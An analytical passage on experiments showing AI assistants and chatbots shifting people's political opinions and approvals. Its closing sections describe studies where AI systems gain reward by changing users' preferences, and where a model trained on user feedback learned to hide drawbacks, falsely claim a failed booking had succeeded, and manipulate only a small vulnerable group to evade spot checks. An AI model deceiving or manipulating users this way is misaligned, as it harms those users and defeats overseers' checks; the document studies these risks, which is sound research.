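About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of the people who disagreed with the assistant noticed its bias, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

Writers may miss an assistant's bias when no single suggestion is unreasonable. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". The bias lay in which true points the assistant raised, which a person checking a draft sentence by sentence can easily overlook.

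In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and warned others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who had no warning, though the researchers had expected a warning to help. The failure of the later warning is especially relevant to ratification. If people had misunderstood something, an explanation might have corrected it, as it can when voters misread a ballot question, but these participants kept their new opinions after learning what the assistant had done. They may have decided that its arguments were good, or not known how to undo its influence.

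Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of conversations with an AI that argues openly. A person who expects a chatbot to argue can look out for its arguments, whereas an autocomplete user is busy writing. But the difference between this result and that of Williams-Ceci and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. In the second of Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, with 1,216 people in three groups, the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance. Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided fewer people among more groups, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which is safer than concluding that they do nothing.

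### Why writing with an assistant might change minds

In the first 2026 experiment, people who read the assistant's arguments as a list changed their opinions less than those who saw them as suggestions. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people found the arguments convincing. Jakesch and colleagues had also doubted this explanation, because participants' writing favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. Their evidence is weaker, since nobody measured participants' opinions while they were writing.

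The list isn't a perfect comparison either, because people saw it once, before they began, and could skim it. The suggestions kept appearing at the cursor, and several of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees found them hard to ignore. At least part of the difference could come from people paying closer attention to the same arguments when they appeared as suggestions.

Another explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions infer them from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written five sentences in favour of testing may conclude that she supports it. The choice-blindness experiments fit this theory, because people who explained an answer they had not given moved further towards it. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same shift, but on the grounds that people adjust an opinion that conflicts with what they wrote.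 The autocomplete experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If people infer their opinions from their writing, those who accept more suggestions should shift more. Jakesch and colleagues report that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, but these people were also more likely to have agreed with it from the start. About 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment accepted no suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted, which is the main evidence against self-perception.

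However, people can take up an assistant's ideas without accepting its words. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the suggestions and essays by topic, such as addiction or loneliness. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this correlation may run the other way, because the model continues what a writer has already begun. But interviewees also described picking up new topics from the suggestions, and one said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves.

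The suggestions may also have kept one side's arguments fresh in people's minds when they answered the survey. This would explain why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, but a list of arguments should have a similar effect. The researchers therefore conclude in the published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the result. In the preprint, they had also attributed part of the influence to people writing the biased views into their own text. The more cautious published claim is better supported, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism.

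Finally, people may have deferred to the assistant as an expert. In 2023, even among those who disagreed with it, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

How much a ratifier's approval is worth depends partly on why their opinion changed. If the assistant supplied a good argument the ratifier had overlooked, the approval may be better informed. But if the ratifier inferred their opinion from a text the assistant helped write, they have reasoned in a circle, treating the drafter's words as evidence of what they themselves want.

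### Deliberate bias and short sessions

In all three experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. Ordinary assistants are usually less one-sided, but they can still lean. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that 21% of texts against gun control came out in favour of it after GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote them, while fewer than 1% changed in the opposite direction. On the death penalty, 11% of supportive texts came out opposed, and 1.6% of opposed texts came out supportive. These figures describe the rewritten texts, not what the writers believed afterwards.

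Writers don't always follow an assistant. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, says earlier findings are mixed on whether bias passes from assistants to writers. In one study it cites, people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

Each participant wrote one short essay online, and nothing depended on the result. The 2023 task took about six minutes and paid $1.50. None of the three experiments measured whether the new opinions lasted, so the shifts could have faded within days. Repeated use could also have made them larger.

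Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested longer use of a general chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people an assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Four in ten of these users never saw the policy mentioned, and the others saw only brief mentions.

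The same platform had a larger effect when people had to discuss the topic. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Participants were talking with the chatbot, not writing with it, but the result suggests that some influence of this kind can last. It also suggests that the small eight-week result offers little reassurance about drafting, because everyday users of a chatbot rarely raise a given policy, whereas someone reviewing a draft has to think about its subject.

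### Editing a draft before approving it

A ratifier who reads a finished proposal and signs it is most like the people who read the list of arguments, so the autocomplete results probably overstate the influence on such a reader. They apply better to a ratifier who edits the draft or comments on it, although institutions often treat edits and comments as a sign of more careful approval.

The assistant's framing still influenced what Bhat and colleagues' interviewees wrote, even when they edited or argued against its suggestions. One accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society", then deleted "overall" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms, but kept the main claim. Another disliked the assistant's positive suggestions and wrote arguments against them, so the suggestions still determined the subject. People commenting on an AI draft may likewise concentrate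 on the issues it raises, even if they are hostile to it.

The freedom to reject suggestions also seems to have made people more willing to accept them. One interviewee admitted drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with that, saying "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". The veto test relies on the same freedom as a safeguard.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a ratifier editing an AI draft, in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI version only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph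 in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which version was which judged the person to be more extreme and more confident when they read the AI version.

Most writers said they would not want an assistant to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did. In a follow-up, disclaimers about this tendency did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. These results don't show that the writers' own opinions changed. The AI version may sometimes have expressed a strong opinion better than the writer could, and about half of those who preferred it said it reflected their view better. Still, they had each already written down their opinion independently, and few corrected the draft after comparing it with what they had written.

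A legislator with advisers and a public position to defend may be harder to influence than these participants. Whole documents also don't interrupt a reader's thoughts every few seconds as autocomplete does. None of these experiments asked people to approve a specific proposal over the status quo, so they can't show how often a half-point shift would change a vote from no to yes.

Röttger and colleagues also tried to make the drafts more faithful. They had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but people preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The more faithful drafts also seemed less clear and confident, which may be why people chose them less often. A company that trained its assistant to maximise users' approval could therefore make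 it misrepresent their opinions more.

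## Chatbots that argue for a vote

Unlike an autocomplete tool, which influences people while they write, a chatbot can argue openly for a position and answer objections. Since 2024, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots instructed to change their minds. One of these experiments used a real ballot measure.

### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

In 2024, Massachusetts voted on Question 4, which would have let adults use limited amounts of some psychedelic drugs and allowed licensed facilities to sell them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues explained the measure to 501 people, who marked their position on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued for a yes vote, one that argued for a no vote, or a control chatbot.

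People's starting views determined which conditions they could be assigned to. Strong opponents, who started below 20, got either the yes chatbot or the control, and the yes chatbot raised their support by 14.8 points. The no chatbot lowered support by 5.6 points among strong supporters, who started above 80. Everyone in between got either the yes or the no chatbot, and the yes group ended up 22.7 points more favourable than the no group.

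In a real vote, people in the middle would matter most, because someone near 50 needs only a small push to switch sides. An opponent who began at 10 ended at about 25 on average after talking to the yes chatbot, which is still a clear no. The experiment had no control chatbot for the middle group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from each chatbot. With only 193 people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 28 points.

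The yes chatbot also made strong opponents 17 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics and about 8 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, so people hadn't simply misread the measure. The opponents' views on cannabis barely changed.

The participants were not typical of the electorate. Among them, strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents two to one, but voters rejected the measure by 57% to 43%, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Regulated Access to Psychedelic Substances Initiative (2024)*.

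### Candidates in three countries

Lin and colleagues ran larger experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, people named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, then discussed it for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told these participants that the chatbot was neutral and revealed its instructions in a debriefing afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

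The table shows the difference in support, on a 100-point scale, between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to the other. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
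| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Massachusetts Question 4, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 points | Not tested |

The Massachusetts figure leaves out people with strong views, which probably makes its gap look larger by comparison. Even so, the order is plausible, because most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years and few can have thought as much about licensing psychedelics. Many proposals that reach a ratifier are also ones that few people have thought much about.

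Canadians who talked to the chatbot favouring Mark Carney were 8 points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who talked to the one favouring his rival, Pierre Poilievre. In the US, the equivalent difference for Harris was 3 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the US shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

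### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined why some chatbots persuade better than others. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group.

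The researchers varied the models and their instructions, and could therefore measure how much each change added.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version compared with August 2024) | 3.5 points |
| Using scoring software to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
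| Ten times as much computing power for the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 points |

The first two rows are forms of post-training, which means adjusting a model after it has learned to predict text. The scoring software was a model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a drafter would not need the largest models.

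Tailoring messages to the voter did little to make them more persuasive, although people often worry about it most. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbot was not significantly less persuasive when it knew nothing about the voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

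The more effective changes led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. However, the researchers didn't directly control how many claims a chatbot made, so another feature of the conversations could have caused part of the effect.

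*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

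The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage, doing no better than debaters who had practised against it. Shorter, slower replies differ in more than the number of claims, but people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

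Many of these shifts were large enough to change a yes-or-no answer. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

### More claims, more errors

In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 one.

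The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations. These chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average chatbot made between five and six, of which 16% were inaccurate. People who talked to the more persuasive chatbots therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also 15 or 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

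The errors seem to be a side effect of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A drafter who wants approval therefore has little reason either to lie or to check the facts, since accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much people suspected the persuader of making things up.

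In *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, Petrova (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more false statements when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though chatbots on both sides had the same instructions to be factual.

### How long the shifts last

About a third of the shift in the US presidential experiment remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later. In the 2025 British trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

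In September 2026, Hackenburg's team recontacted people from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining AI effect is modest, but it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

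A persuasive effect that lasts a month may be enough for a drafter, because a ratifier's approval still stands after the effect fades. If a chatbot persuades a school district's voters to approve a 20-year bond, they will still have to repay it even if most of them return to their earlier views within a year.

Because the shift fades, an approval given just after such a conversation is a poor guide to what the ratifier will want later, and the drafter often chooses when to hold the vote. The fading doesn't show that the original shift was a mistake, since people also forget good reasons.

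### Learning the facts or hearing one side

If a chatbot's claim that a school roof is failing holds up when a voter checks it, her approval of the loan is good evidence that the loan suits her, even though the drafter supplied the argument. If the claim is false, her approval shows only what she would want if it were true.

The experiments measured shifts immediately, before people had time to check the claims. A voter who had just heard 37 of them could hardly have checked them all anyway. The overall shift therefore combines the effects of accurate reasons that people would keep and false ones that they would drop, and the proportions can't be determined from it.

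Accurate claims can also mislead if they all support one side. Random assignment made the two Massachusetts middle groups alike on average, so they should have reached about the same average view if both had heard the full case for and against Question 4. But they ended up 22.7 points apart. At least one group must therefore have been more than 11 points from that shared view, whatever it was, even if neither chatbot made a false claim.

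Honest information can't move rational people in a predictable direction if they know how the sender selected it. But voters who think a chatbot is neutral don't know to discount what it says. A drafter who gave voters a chatbot that argued for a yes vote could not treat their support as evidence that they shared the drafter's preferences, because a chatbot that argued for a no vote would have produced a different result from the same people.

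Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no better. A voter who would otherwise have seen only a slogan may learn more from a one-sided chatbot. That is a fair defence of the chatbot, but her approval still isn't independent of the drafter.

### Whether voters would listen

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation, and few voters would choose to spend several minutes being lectured by a campaign's chatbot. The best support for this objection comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. At the end, some people who had used an ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. The researchers treated support for payments of $1,500 a month as a yes vote on an imaginary ballot proposal. The single conversation moved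 the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

The covert version rarely had an opening to argue, and its remarks on basic income had a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that used covert persuasion could lose customers.

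A ratifier may have their own reason to discuss a proposal with a chatbot, such as wanting a contract explained. Even the paid participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial averaged seven exchanges, though they could have stopped after two.

The effects also extended beyond survey answers to donations. In the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with a professional fundraiser or an AI. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

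Velez and colleagues note that persuasion usually has smaller effects in real campaigns than in experiments, partly because most voters never receive the message. For a rough estimate of how many voters a chatbot would have to reach, suppose that a conversation with it moves votes by 21 points, as the one about basic income did, and that the other side does nothing. The yes side on Question 4 needed almost 7 more points to win, so about a third of all voters would have had to talk to its chatbot. In a vote as close as Pennsylvania's 51–49 result on judges' retirement, one voter in twenty would be enough.

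Opponents can use chatbots too, and voters who hear both sides are better placed to judge. But a voter may talk to only one side's chatbot. One side's chatbot may also be more persuasive than the other's. According to Velez and colleagues, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

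Many proposals have no organised opposition. Nobody campaigns against a clause in an employment contract, and a little-noticed ballot measure may not attract a campaign either. Agreement that a drafter has shaped may count as legitimate only if opponents were competing for it too, but a drafter can't assume that there are any.

### Voters who asked chatbots in 2026

In the 2026 US midterms, some voters asked chatbots for advice without any campaign prompting them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. On the eve of the election, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

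The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a liberal Democrat who used Claude before the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She asked it for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic advice on stopping the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. The voter had supplied the goal, so Claude mainly advised her on how to achieve it. Someone who asks whether a ballot measure is a good idea leaves more for the chatbot to decide.

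In the last week of September, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also found that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states with May primaries. These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many voters asked a chatbot about the election at least once.

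None of these figures separates ballot propositions from other political questions. Anthropic ran more than 600 test prompts to see whether Claude would search the web for current information about the midterms, but the example topics it lists (candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races) don't include propositions. Advice may have the most influence on proposition votes, because the ballot gives no party label and voters often know little about the propositions. The Massachusetts result is consistent with this, but it comes from a chatbot instructed to take a side, not one answering a voter's question.

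A voter may also consult the same kind of system that wrote the proposal. Suppose a school board drafts its bond measure with a chatbot, and the draft emphasises safe classrooms. A voter who asks the same model about it may hear about safe classrooms again and take this as independent confirmation. Nobody has to intend this, since a model that tends to raise certain considerations when drafting may raise them again when advising. She could ask for the best case against the bond, but the objections she hears would still come from the same model.

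## An AI that drafts statements for a group to endorse

In the persuasion trials, researchers told each chatbot which side to take. A drafter can also take no side and look for wording that as many people as possible will approve. Google DeepMind built such a system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how they trained and tested it with 5,734 UK residents.

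### How the machine works

Suppose five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a paragraph in private. A language model uses the five paragraphs to draft 16 candidate statements for the whole group. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the statements. A voting rule then combines the five predicted rankings to pick a winner. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

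The machine repeats this process to produce a few statements, which the participants rate and rank themselves. Each person then writes a private criticism of the group's favourite. The machine drafts new statements from the criticisms and the original opinions, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The participants never talk to each other. They know that an algorithm writes the statements. They have more say than a referendum voter because they can criticise a draft, but the AI writes every version.

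DeepMind trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings. This training on human approval mattered more than size, since the machine seems to have done better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model without it. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

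### How often people preferred the AI's statement

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the group's opinions fairly.

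In three other experiments, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so because they had put effort into criticising the first version. The researchers therefore had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank new statements, some drafted with their criticisms and some without. They ranked the ones that used their criticisms higher. They had made the same effort in either case, so the advantage must have come from the content of the criticisms.

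### Fitting the statement to the people or moving the people

A drafter can win high approval by fitting the draft to what people already think, or by moving people towards the draft. The experiment with the criticisms is good evidence that the AI fitted its drafts to people's views. But participants' ratings of their own positions also changed between the start and end of the session.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. If nobody is neutral, that is a net four in every hundred people switching to the larger side. In one experiment, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

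Reading other people's views does not seem to explain the change. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not grow. But they also skipped the criticism stage, so they may have thought less about the issues. Groups seem to have converged even in rounds where they preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that the process caused the change, not something peculiar to AI. The act of choosing may also have contributed. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak.

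Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group in 30%. Yet in 67% of rounds, they said the group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. The 60% and 67% must overlap, so in at least 27% of rounds participants preferred the group statement while reporting that their view had not changed. The AI may have put their view better than they had, or their view may have shifted without their noticing.

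The published data suggest that people approved the AI's statements both because the statements fit their existing views and because reading them changed some people's minds. Fit probably explains most of the approval, since so few people changed sides. How much each contributed is uncertain because participants rated each statement after reading it, so the ratings already included any change of mind it caused.

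Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the statistical evidence for that shift is weaker. Both proposals would have lost a referendum before the assembly and won one after it. Views on Brexit did not change.

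The researchers checked whether bias in the AI had caused these shifts. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were not significantly more likely to move towards it. But this check only compared groups with one another, so it would have missed a shift common to all of them, which the AI could have caused by stressing the same considerations in every group. The assembly also had no groups that discussed the questions without the AI.

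### Whether the machine overrode minorities

A drafter that wants broad approval could ignore a minority and please everyone else. Tessler and colleagues checked for this using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and measured where each text fell between a clear yes and a clear no. The scores correlated reasonably well with participants' own ratings (0.64). Nearly all the group statements (96%) fell within the range of opinions in their group.

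The researchers then treated each statement as a weighted mixture of the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. The criticisms therefore gave minorities more than a proportional share of the text.

The participants, however, tended to move towards the majority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, majorities would have tended to shrink, because they had more members to lose. A statement can therefore represent a minority generously while some of that minority's members move towards the majority. The text analysis is good evidence that the AI did not leave minority views out of the draft, but it can't show whether the draft, the criticism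 stage or something else changed participants' positions.

### Criticism and follow-up work

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training target, the data and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. In a paper with Oleart, she relates this to a wider habit of treating political problems as technical ones. A Communications of the ACM blog post, *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation, which a machine that keeps participants apart can't easily do.

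The machine also doesn't give participants any new information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine only searches for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five participants share a mistake, the statement they approve may contain it.

In the original paper, Tessler and colleagues had already accepted that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and recommended using the machine within a larger process. They added that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This answers part of Volpe's objection, but it makes approval harder to interpret, since someone who endorses a statement for that reason may not want what it proposes.

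Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 follow-up that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That is only mild reassurance, because most people whose opinions shifted when they used a biased autocomplete also denied that it had influenced them. The researchers also note that participants could misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. In a large group, a machine designed to win endorsement might produce bland statements with little content, and nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in stages, so that people can inspect the statements at every level. They also suggest showing participants the model's predictions of their preferences so that participants can correct any errors.

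*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because participants in existing systems still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. If a representative also approved statements on someone's behalf, the approval would only be a prediction of what that person would have approved.

### Why training on approval can reward changing people

Tessler told a journalist that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). That describes the aim, but the training data show only how much people liked a statement, not why, so a statement that changes a reader's view can get the same rating as one that matches it.

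Division within a group also limits how well any statement can fit all its members. Suppose two people have ideal points of 0.2 and 0.8. A statement at 0.5 is 0.3 away from each, and any other statement is further from one of them. If their ideal points move to 0.4 and 0.6, the same statement is only 0.1 away from each. A drafter whose only goal is approval therefore does better when people's views move closer together, even if it has no preferred policy.

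Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such incentives. In the standard model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions, a fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the person's scoring change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. If θ is the person's state of mind and *a* is the AI's action, one natural target for training is the total

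*R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + *R*(θ₃, *a*₃) + …,

in which the person judges each action by the preferences they have at that step.

In the main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. At first, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more. If the system leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original state of mind.

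Leaving Bob alone for *n* steps earns 10*n* points. Showing him conspiracy theories every time loses 100 points at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Changing Bob this way earns less over two steps (0 points against 20) but more over any longer run.

| What the system does for three steps | Judged by Bob's preferences at each step | Judged by his original preferences | Judged by his changed preferences |
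|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

The system can convert Bob simply by choosing whatever earns the highest total, even if converting him isn't its goal. Bob's approval is sincere from the second step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be reversed. If the AI can earn a higher average score after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, changing them is the best strategy over a long enough period.

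Asking for Bob's verdict only at the end makes the problem worse. Changing him then raises the score even in a single step, because he judges as a believer and gives 100 points instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, because people judge an answer after reading it. The ratings that trained the Habermas Machine were also given after reading.

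If Bob is already a believer when he first uses the system, scoring it by his original preferences rewards it for keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the AI and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows a strategy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this means leaving him alone.

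That rule would also forbid some influence that people might welcome. The same numbers apply to a fitness app that nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudges at first but wants more of them once she feels energetic. Her later approval isn't enough to justify the app, because Bob approves just as strongly after his conversion and the two cases have the same scores.

The Habermas Machine has less opportunity for this kind of influence than Bob's system, because it selects statements using predicted rankings and stops after two rounds. The risk would be greater if an assistant met the same people every week and its developer kept retraining it on their approval. Having a system plan over shorter periods removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later, but not for influence that is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait.

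### What models learn from user feedback

Carroll's model shows that an incentive exists, but training might never produce a system that exploits it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Although Llama had already had safety training, it learned harmful ways to earn good ratings within a few rounds.

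The clearest case of the chatbot influencing people's decisions involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The researchers had these users rate the rest of the conversation more highly if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. In another setting, where the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.

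In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. High average approval, or a check on a random sample of conversations, could therefore hide harmful replies to a small group.

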